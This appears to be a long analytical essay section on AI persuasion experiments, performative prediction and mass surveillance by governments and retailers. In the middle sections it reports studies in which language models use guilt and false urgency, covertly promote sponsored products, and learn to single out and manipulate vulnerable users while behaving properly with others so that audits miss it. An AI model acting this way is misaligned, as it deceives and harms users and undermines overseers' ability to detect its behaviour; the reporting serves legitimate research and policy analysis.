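A system that acts on its forecasts changes the behaviour it later learns from, a problem called performative prediction. Suppose a woman would spend 10% of her viewing time on sport if a video site never recommended any, and each percentage point of sport in her recommendations adds half a point. The site forecasts 60% and fills 60% of her recommendations with sport, and she spends 40% of her time on it (10 + 0.5 × 60). The site then lowers both the forecast and the share of recommendations to 40%, and her sport viewing falls to 30%. After several more rounds, the forecast settles at 20% and matches her viewing, but half of that viewing happens only because the site recommended sport.

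### Persuasion and manipulation

Changing someone's mind is often harmless or even kind, as when a doctor persuades a patient to take her blood pressure tablets by giving reasons the patient can weigh for herself. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that secrecy distinguishes manipulation, because a manipulator covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. The distinction also matters in law, since the EU bans some manipulative AI but not persuasion.

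A company can use personal data to persuade or to manipulate. A savings company that knows a woman has just had twins could persuade her with an honest estimate of what two university educations cost. It could also manipulate her by waiting until three in the morning, when she is too tired to compare offers, to send one that "expires tonight".

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, either by talking to a model that had a hidden goal or by reading cards that favoured one side. In some conversations the researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency.

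On public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained such tactics when the researchers had asked for them, and 8.8% did when the model had only the hidden goal. The model changed more minds than the cards did, but using the tactics over three times as often made no detectable difference. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief. On supplements, though, the version asked to use the tactics reversed more people's preferences than the other version or the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues left highly personalised manipulation to future research.

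Hidden influence can also work without emotional pressure. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as "sponsored" and let 2,012 people choose a book to keep.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
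| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |
| Chatbot told to promote them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% |

Only 14.6% of the people who used the covert version of the chatbot reported noticing any bias. The covert version fits Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation better than the labelled version does, though the labelled version sold more sponsored books. After the researchers explained the trick, most people who had preferred their book to a dollar in cash still did. The experiment did not vary how much information the chatbot had about each reader, and it included no human bookseller on commission, so it does not show that prediction made the chatbot more persuasive or that the chatbot was more persuasive than a person.

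### Experiments with and without personal data

The experiment that made psychological targeting famous used Facebook advertisements. In 2017 Sandra Matz and three colleagues used people's Likes to select audiences of women who were probably extraverted or introverted, then showed them beauty advertisements written for one type or the other. Women who saw the matching advertisement were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women who saw the mismatched one. The campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, about one per 8,000 people.

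Comparing matched with mismatched messages exaggerates the gain from targeting. In the example with messages A and B, matched messages beat mismatched ones by 10 points but the best single message by only 5. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more damaging objection in 2018. Facebook shows an advertisement to the people it expects to respond, rather than to a random part of its audience, so the extraverts who saw one version may have differed from the extraverts who saw the other. Matz and her colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results, but without random assignment it is hard to be sure.

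In an experiment published in 2025, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and two colleagues randomly assigned 900 Americans to short online debates with either another participant or GPT-4, then a leading language model. Some debaters, human and AI, received six facts about their opponent, such as age, education and political party. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that its opponent would move towards its side were 81% higher than for a human debater without them. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not clearly better than a human. Human debaters who received the facts did no better than those who didn't.

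Most larger experiments found much smaller effects. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people. Messages based on the reader's own demographic and political details moved opinion by 4.8 points and untargeted ones by 6.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models in conversations with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. It compared three methods of personalisation. One showed the model the person's initial opinion and their written reasons for it. The other two also used nine facts about the person, such as age and party, to train either the model that wrote the replies or a second model that chose between replies. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no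 method added more than one point in any experiment. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.3 points to the 8.3 it achieved with basic instructions.

The 2024 and 2025 results are compatible, because an experiment with 8,587 people could easily fail to detect a gain of half a point. A campaign in a close election might still want that half point, particularly if personalising the messages costs almost nothing.

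Personalisation can also backfire. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people about an imaginary city building flood barriers. A chatbot then argued against the budget that experts had recommended. In some conversations it said it would explain things in terms of the person's work or hobbies, and in some it used praise and emojis. The chatbot persuaded people most when it did neither. Adding either feature alone made it less persuasive, and adding both did no better than adding neither. A human salesman who opened every answer by mentioning the customer's hobbies would probably put people off too.

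Yazan and colleagues also describe how a research team corrected its own finding about personalisation. In three experiments on voters, Hause Lin and colleagues gave every participant a chatbot that knew their political preferences, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the chatbot's most effective strategy. A fourth experiment compared chatbots that personalised their answers with chatbots that did not, and the difference was not significant.

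The clearest recent evidence in favour of targeting comes from a study of financial advice. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymous shares, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the investors, it framed the argument around their job, income, family and values, but kept the evidence and recommended ranking the same.

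Tailoring raised the proportion of investors who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. Not all of the extra changes favoured the AI's ranking, but average movement towards it rose from 0.98 to 1.48, out of a maximum of 4. The investors noticed the tailoring and reported being more influenced, yet they didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy or correct. However, tailoring had no detectable effect on how likely they said they were to invest. On that measure, the AI moved people towards the share it ranked first and away from the one it ranked last by about 27 points, with or without tailoring. Rahman and colleagues had deliberately chosen shares that were about equally attractive, so a little persuasion could be enough to change how investors ranked them.

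In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested how personalisation and AI authorship affect charity appeals, in two experiments on about 1,300 Americans. Participants read appeals written by people or by a language model, and could donate up to ten cents. Some appeals were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different reader. Accurate personalisation made appeals more effective in one experiment, and false personalisation made them less effective in the other. The AI's appeals raised slightly more money than the human ones across all levels of personalisation, so its advantage did not depend on information about the reader.

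### Systems that learn from people's responses

A good salesman may know nothing about a customer beforehand and still do well by watching how she reacts. Software can do something similar if developers train it on people's responses instead of giving it profiles of them.

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how much a reply would change a person's belief, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted change. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two freely available models, but only about 0.6 points to the effect of leading commercial models.

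The system steered people by predicting their responses, which is necessary for a difference in power. But its predictions may have mostly identified replies that would work on anyone. With the freely available models, the replies it chose contained more factual claims, and giving the predictor personal data helped little.

Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan came closer to steering individuals in 2020. They trained one program to imitate how people make choices and a second to steer the imitation, then tried the second program on new people. In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares, and before each choice the program decided whether each square would earn a reward. It had to assign the same number of rewards to each square over the whole game, so the totals gave players no reason to prefer either. Players still chose the square the program was steering them toward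 about 70% of the time.

The program steered players largely by timing the rewards. It could reward the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and place the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that one. To do this, it had to predict the particular player's next move from their moves so far. The experiment is the best demonstration that a machine can use predictions about a person to steer that person. But the game was very simple and the program controlled every reward, a degree of control no advertiser has in ordinary life. The researchers also did not test whether a clever human could have learned to do the same.

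In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models to earn approval from simulated users, a small minority of whom would reward harmful behaviour, such as encouragement to go back to a drug. The models were not instructed to single anyone out, but even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, a model learned to recognise them from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly with almost everyone else. An inspection could miss this, because an auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

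The users in that experiment were language models following a script. Real people may give fewer clues about their weaknesses, though some describe them to chatbots at length.

### AI against expert persuaders

AI may also have an advantage over human persuaders that doesn't come from having a few facts about the listener. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with much better human persuaders than earlier researchers had used. The humans were professional fundraisers, elite debaters (including four world champions), and the top performers in a persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Each persuader held text conversations with strangers about British policy.

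| Persuader | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | About 9.7 | 4.2 |

The last two rows come from a later round, in which debaters studied the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two rounds did reliably better than the AI.

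The bottom row helps explain why. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also reduced the number of checkable claims in each conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded more, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones.

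These results suggest that AI won by saying more and did not need special insight into the listener. The researchers did not vary what the persuaders knew about the person, so they could not measure how much that knowledge would add. They also disabled copying and pasting to stop people using AI, which meant the debaters could not paste in prepared answers. A call centre with a library of such answers might do better than the debaters did, and several skilled writers answering one person together might do better still.

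The AI also persuaded people to donate more money than professional fundraisers did. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for seven years raised donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI raised them by 21 pence. However, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on new donations about four and a half months later.

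### Why the results conflict

Most of the profiles in these experiments contained little information. It is hard to predict from a man's age, sex and party which of two arguments for a sugar tax he would prefer, so the correlation r in the targeting formula was probably low. None of the experiments gave a model years of someone's private messages, which might raise r considerably. But the lack of detail can't fully explain the small gains, because Hackenburg's team gained less than a point even when the model had people's own reasons for their opinions.

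The comparison group may also hide part of the gain from personalisation, because a chatbot with no profile still learns about people from what they say and can answer the objections they raise. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message. Some of that difference may come from the chatbot adapting to the person, which the researchers did not count as personalisation. It may also come from the extra time and facts in a conversation.

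Single conversations can't show what a system might do after months with the same person. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, went beyond single conversations by having 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot remembered previous conversations, another had a profile of the person from a long questionnaire, and a third had neither.

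People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but personalisation did not add to this. After the first conversation, people with either personalised version were less inclined to take its advice than those without personalisation, though the gap narrowed over the week. People whose chatbot remembered them increased how much they revealed about themselves faster than the others did. Memory might therefore help a persuader indirectly, by getting people to share more personal information. But these chatbots were giving advice, not pursuing a goal of their own, and people used them for only five days.

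*MERIT* (2026) describes a system designed to persuade. It stores which strategies worked on a particular user and why, then uses them in later conversations over several simulated or recorded years.

Its developers report that it keeps track of a user and adapts its replies accordingly, but this does not show that the replies work better on real people.

Changes in opinion are also a poor guide to changes in action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to people about real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the correlations between the two effects were close to zero (0.05 and 0.18). Of eight strategies, supplying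 facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures.

Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A campaign could therefore gain something by giving arguments to opponents and practical encouragement to supporters. It would only need to know whether each person supports the petition, which any canvasser can find out by asking. An experiment that measured only opinions would not detect this gain.

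Until recently there was also little evidence to compare. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed had explicitly used personalisation.

### Whether AI gains more than people do from knowing someone

To show that knowledge of the individual gives AI an advantage over people, researchers need four groups. They have to measure how much personal data improves the AI's results and subtract how much the same data improves a skilled human's:

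AI's extra gain = (AI with data − AI without) − (human with data − human without).

If the AI is simply the better writer, it will do better with and without the data, and the subtraction removes that advantage.

The 2025 debates had all four groups, and their results suggest that AI gains more from personal facts than humans do, since GPT-4 seemed to benefit from the six facts and the human debaters didn't. But the humans were online participants with no particular debating skill and only a few minutes to work out how to use the facts, so a good canvasser might have used them better. GPT-4's gain was also much larger than the gains from personalisation in Hackenburg's bigger experiments, which is a reason to wait for a replication. Caffier's experiments crossed the same two factors, but with ten-cent donations and very broad groups of readers.

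So no study yet shows that AI's knowledge of an individual, as opposed to its general skill at persuasion, gives it an advantage over capable people. The contest with the debaters showed that AI has the general skill. A defender of the efficiency claim can say that this is ordinary persuasion done faster, and the tie at human speed supports this. That defense is weaker if no team of people could ever produce as many relevant arguments during a live conversation, but nobody has tested whether one could.

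The human persuaders in these contests were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between friends can be unusually effective, and that AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom people already know and trust. For example, the husband who won't go to the gym might stay home after reading 37 good reasons from a chatbot, then go because his wife is ready to leave.

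## What happens when prediction is deployed on whole populations

The people in the profiling experiments had agreed to take part, but police forces, immigration agencies and shops make predictions about millions of people who never did. The effects on those millions are the most direct evidence on whether there is a difference from scale, meaning harms that appear only when someone can easily make predictions about everybody.

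### Geofence warrants

Police search more when searching is easy. Google received its first geofence warrant, which requires it to provide data on phones that were near a crime, in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Chatrie*. Crime did not increase at that rate. The warrant in *Chatrie* first produced data on 19 people. If that was typical, the 2020 warrants exposed about 200,000 people, some perhaps more than once, and nearly all of them had only been near a crime.

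Lower cost may not explain the whole increase, because police forces also had to hear about the technique before they could use it. But detectives would not have attempted such searches 11,000 times a year if they had needed to knock on doors to find 19 passers-by a month later.

### Buying location data

Federal agencies have also bought location data without a warrant, and no court appears to have directly ruled on whether they may. The data come from ordinary phone apps. A weather app may pass a phone's location to a data broker, and so may the automatic auction that selects the app's advertisements. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes a broker called Venntel that advertised 15 billion location points a day from more than 250 million devices. Another company's program, Locate X, lets a user draw a boundary around any place on a map, list the phones that were there, and trace where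 each one was before and after. The records carry an advertising number instead of a name, but it isn't hard to guess a phone's owner if it is at the same house every night.

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) paid Venntel a little over $2 million under contracts from 2019 and 2020. If the contracts covered every device Venntel advertised, the data cost about a cent per device. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) later found logs of more than 55,000 searches of such data by CBP and more than 16,000 by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). One CBP employee had used the data to track coworkers.

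Some agencies have stopped buying location data and later resumed. ICE said in January 2024 that it no longer used such data, but in autumn 2025 it signed a $2.3 million contract for tools that include Webloc, which searches phones' location histories. The FBI's director told Congress in 2023 that the bureau was not then buying location data from advertising. Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026) reports that the bureau has since told the Senate it buys location data.

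European agencies buy data too. According to *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), by the think tank Interface, at least three Hungarian intelligence services have used Webloc since 2022, and Norway's oversight committee found its intelligence service's purchases of metadata unlawful. Interface also surveyed the people who oversee intelligence agencies in eleven democracies. All but one of the delegations said nobody told them when an agency signed a new contract for such data.

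### Joining records at ICE

An agency learns more by combining its records. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* uses internal documents and an official's sworn testimony to describe a tool that Palantir, a data-analysis company, makes for ICE. ELITE maps possible deportation targets, shows a dossier on each person, and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. ICE uses it to find places where many such people might live.

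Some of ICE's data came from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. In December 2025 a federal judge allowed health officials to give ICE certain details, such as home addresses, about immigrants without lawful status. Joffe-Block (2026), in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*, reports that in January the officials sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally, and that ICE passed it to Palantir. ICE was supposed to delete the file. In July the government admitted that health officials had sent it again by mistake, and a wider search then found that half a dozen ICE users still had the January copy. ICE said it had not used the re-sent file for law enforcement.

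A clerk could look up one patient's address, but an agency needs the joined records of a whole city to choose a neighbourhood by the number of targets in it. Everyone who lives there may then encounter armed officers, including people who appear in no database. Immigrants who hear about the file may also avoid hospitals. Simple software could cause both harms, so this is good evidence that a difference can come from scale. It would help to know how often the address score is right and how many arrests began with a Medicaid record, but Palantir and DHS did not answer questions from Fortune (2026) about how ICE uses ELITE.

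Much less is certain about intelligence agencies' use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, draws on leaks, procurement papers and officials' speeches. It concludes that agencies "appear" to use AI to make sense of vast quantities of data, and that the AI can "likely" map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026) alleges that software used by the federal government treats criticism of the Trump administration as suspicious. *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (Patel, 2026) argues that the Pentagon could use language models and purchased data against Americans.

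| Practice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| CBP and ICE bought phone location data | Contracts, search logs and an inspector general's report |
| ICE gave Palantir Medicaid data it should not have had | Court filings |
| ICE uses ELITE to decide where to look for people | Internal documents and sworn testimony |
| Intelligence agencies use AI to predict movements and pick targets | Inference from leaks, procurement papers and speeches |
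| Software marks criticism of the government as suspicious | Campaigners' allegation |
| The Pentagon applies language models to purchased data on Americans | Argument about what it could do |

Collecting data does not guarantee useful predictions. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much data the US National Security Agency was collecting, the agency struggled to show Congress results. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, writes that it could point only to one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Ball thinks the agency had collected far more than it could analyse, and that AI now removes this limit. That is plausible, but faster analysis may also produce more false leads.

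### Screening 330 million people

Suppose a government screens 330 million people for a trait that one person in 100,000 has, such as planning a terrorist attack. Its program catches 99% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 3,267 of the 3,300 real cases, along with about 3.3 million innocent people. About 999 of every 1,000 people flagged are innocent. If checking each person took an hour, 1,650 investigators would need a year to check everyone flagged.

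The government could test the flagged people again. This table assumes that each new test has the same error rates and that its errors are independent of those in earlier tests.

| Flagged by | Real cases | Innocent people | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 3,267 | 3,299,967 | 0.1% |
| Two tests | 3,234 | 33,000 | 9% |
| Three tests | 3,202 | 330 | 91% |

Making the tests independent is hard. If the program flags a man because he shares a name with a suspect, every later test that uses his name may flag him again. If the second test repeated half of the first test's false alarms, 1.65 million innocent people would remain on the list, compared with 33,000 if the tests were independent.

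A suspicious neighbour makes the same sort of mistake, probably more often, but only about a few dozen people. The 3.3 million false alarms also make the real ones harder to find, which a single bad guess does not do. This counts against one possible defence of the efficiency claim, that 3.3 million false accusations are the same wrong repeated 3.3 million times.

Systems that look up existing records can do much better. DHS runs one called SAVE, which checks people's citizenship in government databases. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May 2026 that officials had run about 60 million voters' names through it since April 2025. *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (News From The States, 2026) reports that an examination of the program found that 22% of the people it flagged as possible noncitizens were citizens. Its precision was therefore 78%, which may be good enough for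 deciding whose papers to check but is far too low for deciding who can vote.

DHS also told Congress that its employees got the right answer in 98% of manual checks in 2025, down from 99% the year before. The 98% applies only to the cases that employees checked by hand, which are a small and unusually difficult part of the total, so it does not imply that SAVE was wrong about 2% of 60 million voters, or 1.2 million people.

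Even a correct match can lead to a false accusation. DHS said it had found about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia. In *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all*, Groves (2026) reports that most of these people had applied to register but were still "pending", so they had never been on the rolls.

### The same mistake everywhere

SAVE is especially likely to wrongly flag citizens who were born abroad, because its records don't always show when an immigrant became a citizen. The Texas Tribune reports that 27 states have agreed to use it. A naturalised citizen with a gap in the records could be flagged in one of these states, move to another and be flagged again. One state's election office told clerks to temporarily bar flagged voters before anyone had verified the result. DHS also receives the names of flagged voters for possible criminal investigation.

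Correlated error is the general name for this problem, which also arises when many employers use one hiring program. In practice, employers' mistakes are neither fully independent nor identical. Take the earlier example, in which each of ten employers wrongly rejects one good applicant in five. Let c be the chance that all ten decisions follow from one shared judgement, and suppose the decisions are otherwise independent. The chance that a good applicant loses all ten jobs is then

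c × 0.2 + (1 − c) × 0.2¹⁰.

If c is only 10%, this comes to about 2%, or nearly 200,000 times the chance with independent employers. Even a little sharing therefore raises the chance greatly. Human employers also share some mistakes.

Employers that buy software from different companies may still wrongly reject many of the same applicants. In 2025 Elliot Kim and three colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. To show that software is worse than people in this respect, researchers would need to measure how often human recruiters wrongly reject the same applicants.

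### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be wrong or fraudulent. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications without being told why the scores were high, as Amnesty International explained in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The country's data protection authority found in 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

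Rules written by people made the consequences severe. Parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, and some owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials treated many as fraudsters and refused them normal repayment plans. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until 2019. The scandal harmed tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

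Officials did some of the worst damage without the model. In 2014, a team that suspected one childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud stopped the benefits of about 300 families. The software arguably only helped a harsh bureaucracy choose whom to pursue, which supports the efficiency claim. But it did so nationwide, and parents could hardly contest a score that officials could not explain.

More than a thousand children of affected parents went into care, and many people blamed the scandal for breaking up their families. In 2022 Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, compared affected families with similar unaffected ones and found that children in the two groups had gone into care about equally often. Without the second group, people would have concluded that the scandal had caused most of the removals. It may still have caused some of them, because an average doesn't show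 what happened to a particular family.

### Individually set prices

A shop that can predict what each customer would pay can charge each a different price. Suppose one customer would pay $10 for a lamp and another $4. Ignoring costs, a shop that sets a single price earns the most by charging $10 and losing the second sale. Individual prices would let it sell to both. But if the second customer would pay $6, the best single price is $6, and individual pricing makes the first customer pay $4 more.

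Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested individual pricing with ZipRecruiter, a website that charges businesses to advertise jobs. The site charged new customers random prices, and the economists used the results to predict how each kind of business would respond to different prices. They estimated that individual prices would raise profits by 19% compared with the most profitable single price. Customers would lose overall, although more than 60% of them would pay less.

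It is harder to find out how often ordinary shops do this. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published early findings from documents it had demanded from companies that sell pricing tools and advice. These companies could use a shopper's location, browsing history and even mouse movements to set prices or choose which products to display. The companies whose documents the FTC had reviewed had at least 250 clients. But the FTC's staff illustrated the practice with hypothetical shoppers, such as a new parent who sees the more expensive baby thermometers first. The findings are good evidence that the tools exist, but not of how many people have paid more because of them.

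Patents and sales pitches are weaker evidence, since companies patent many things they never use and vendors exaggerate. Executives' remarks can mislead too. Delta Air Lines' president told investors in 2024 that AI pricing could eventually produce a fare for each individual. The next year Delta told US senators that it did not set individual fares using personal data and had no plans to.

Researchers can instead look at the prices people see. In 2014, Aniko Hannak and colleagues compared the prices and product listings that about 300 real users saw on 16 shopping and travel sites with those that control accounts saw at the same moment. The controls mattered because online prices change constantly, so two shoppers may see different prices for reasons unrelated to who they are. Nine of the sites displayed different prices or ordered the products differently for some users.

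In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, published a test in which 437 volunteers checked the same groceries on Instacart, a delivery service. Prices for the same item at the same shop and time differed by as much as 23%. Instacart said it varied prices at random and did not use personal data, and it soon ended the practice. The volunteers could not tell why their prices differed. To find out, researchers would need accounts that are identical except for one personal detail, such as income or past purchases.

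Market traders have long guessed that tourists would pay more and charged them a higher price. But a tourist can listen to what the next customer pays, or walk to another stall. If every shopper sees a private price, nobody knows what the usual price is, and shops face less pressure to keep it down. That would be a harm from scale, but the evidence so far does not show that it is common.

### How people behave when they feel watched

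People who think they are being watched may stop doing harmless things, which lawyers call a chilling effect. This effect matters for the efficiency claim because it can harm people even if nobody has made a prediction about them.

Snowden's revelations gave researchers a chance to test whether awareness of surveillance changes what people read and search for. Jonathon Penney counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. Views had been rising until the revelations began in June 2013, then dropped suddenly and kept falling. Views of other groups of articles did not follow the same pattern. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied 282 Google search terms in 11 countries and found that people afterward searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

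Both studies compared sensitive topics with others, but neither had a comparison group of people who had not heard the news. Interest in terrorism may also have already been fading after the Boston Marathon bombing that April. And the counts would fall whether people stopped reading about a subject or switched to a more private way of reading about it.

Random assignment solves the problem of timing. In an experiment published in 2016, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded a random subset of 255 people that the government monitors what they do online, then asked all of them how willing they would be to comment on an imaginary Facebook post about American air strikes. The reminder made some people less willing to express an opinion they thought was unpopular. But answers about an imaginary post, given a few minutes after one reminder, are a poor guide to how people behave after years of being watched.

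The most relevant evidence on AI comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja et al., 2023), which combined Chinese records of protests and of local police purchases of facial-recognition technology. Good weather normally brings more protests, but this effect was weaker in places that had bought more of the technology. This suggests that the technology discouraged people from protesting or helped the police stop them. Officials can't choose the weather, so the result is more convincing than a simple count of protests, though places that bought more of the technology may also have tightened control in other ways.

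Surveillance in East Germany did similar harm without AI. The Stasi, the country's secret police, recruited more informers in some regions than in others. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighbouring counties on either side of regional borders. Where there had been more informers, people still trusted one another less and earned less many years after the Stasi had gone. Watching a whole population therefore does lasting damage that a few prying neighbours would not. The Stasi needed about 90,000 employees and well over 100,000 informers to watch some 16 million people, but AI could let a government do much of that work with a small staff.

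### Solved crimes and early warnings

Prediction also does good, and measuring its benefits requires a comparison group, just as measuring its harms does. Police used a geofence warrant to solve the robbery in *Chatrie*, but the Supreme Court noted some uncertainty about how often the technique works. A list of solved cases cannot resolve that uncertainty, because the police might have solved some of them anyway.

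The evidence for cameras is better. In 2019 Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of research and found that crime fell by about 13% in places with surveillance cameras, relative to similar places without them. Predicting individuals has had less encouraging results. In 2013 the Chicago police used a computer model to list 426 people at high risk of being involved in a shooting. Researchers at the RAND Corporation found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it. They were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, and the police seem to have used the list more to find suspects than to protect people.

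The clearest success is in medicine. In a trial in Taiwan, Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues (2024) had an AI read the heart traces of 15,965 hospital patients. When a patient in a randomly chosen half seemed likely to die, the AI warned the doctors. Within 90 days, 3.6% of that half had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. But hospitals also use systems that work badly. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found that it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alarms about 18% of all patients.

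A benefits office could run a trial like the Taiwanese one by giving its investigators fraud scores for a random half of applicants. That would measure how the scores affect those applicants, but it would miss any chilling effect, since applicants in both halves would know that the office scores people. To detect that effect, the government would have to introduce the system in randomly chosen towns first and count how many eligible families in each town, with or without the system, stopped applying.

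## Limits set by law and by AI developers

A benefits office that scores applicants for fraud risk collects facts about them, combines the facts into a file, infers the risk from the file and acts on the result. It usually uses software that another organisation built. Legislators, courts and developers can set limits at any of these points, but a limit at one may not address a problem at another.

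| Where the limit acts | Example | Difference it answers | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | A warrant for location data | Scale | Strangers' data can reveal the same fact |
| Joining | A ban on merging two agencies' files | Scale | One company may already hold everything |
| Inference | A right to challenge a guess about one's health | Capability and scale | People seldom learn that anyone has made the guess |
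| Use | A ban on exploiting a gambler's weakness | Power, and some harms from scale | A prediction on file can frighten people before anybody uses it |
| The system | A chatbot that refuses to compile dossiers | All three | It binds only the company that adopts it |

A difference in capability would be especially hard to handle with rules about data collection, because those rules depend on people being able to roughly guess what a fact will reveal. People can't do that if a machine infers something from a receipt that no human would.

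### Collecting and joining data

*Chatrie* left open whether the police may buy location data without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have required law enforcement and intelligence agencies to get a court order for many of the records they buy from data brokers. The House of Representatives passed it by 219 votes to 199, as The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* notes. The House vote took place in April 2024, but the bill lapsed because the Senate never voted on it. The Biden administration opposed it, partly because foreign governments and private companies could still have bought the same data. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) still presents new privacy legislation as an option for Congress, along with leaving the matter to the courts.

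In 2025, Montana became the first state to stop its own agencies from buying such data. The Trump administration's framework for AI legislation, published in March 2026, recommends that federal law override state AI laws. The Regulatory Review objects that the framework never mentions the Fourth Amendment, so states that have restricted geofence warrants or facial recognition could lose those limits with nothing to replace them.

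Chatbot conversations may become the most useful data for predicting people, because people tell chatbots their plans. As of May 2026, federal courts did not appear to have decided whether the Fourth Amendment protects these conversations, according to the Congressional Research Service. Investigators seem to get warrants for some of them anyway, under a 1986 statute on stored communications. In one child exploitation case, federal agents knew only a suspect's online username, but he had told an undercover investigator that he once asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. In September 2025 the agents got a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user who had typed that question.

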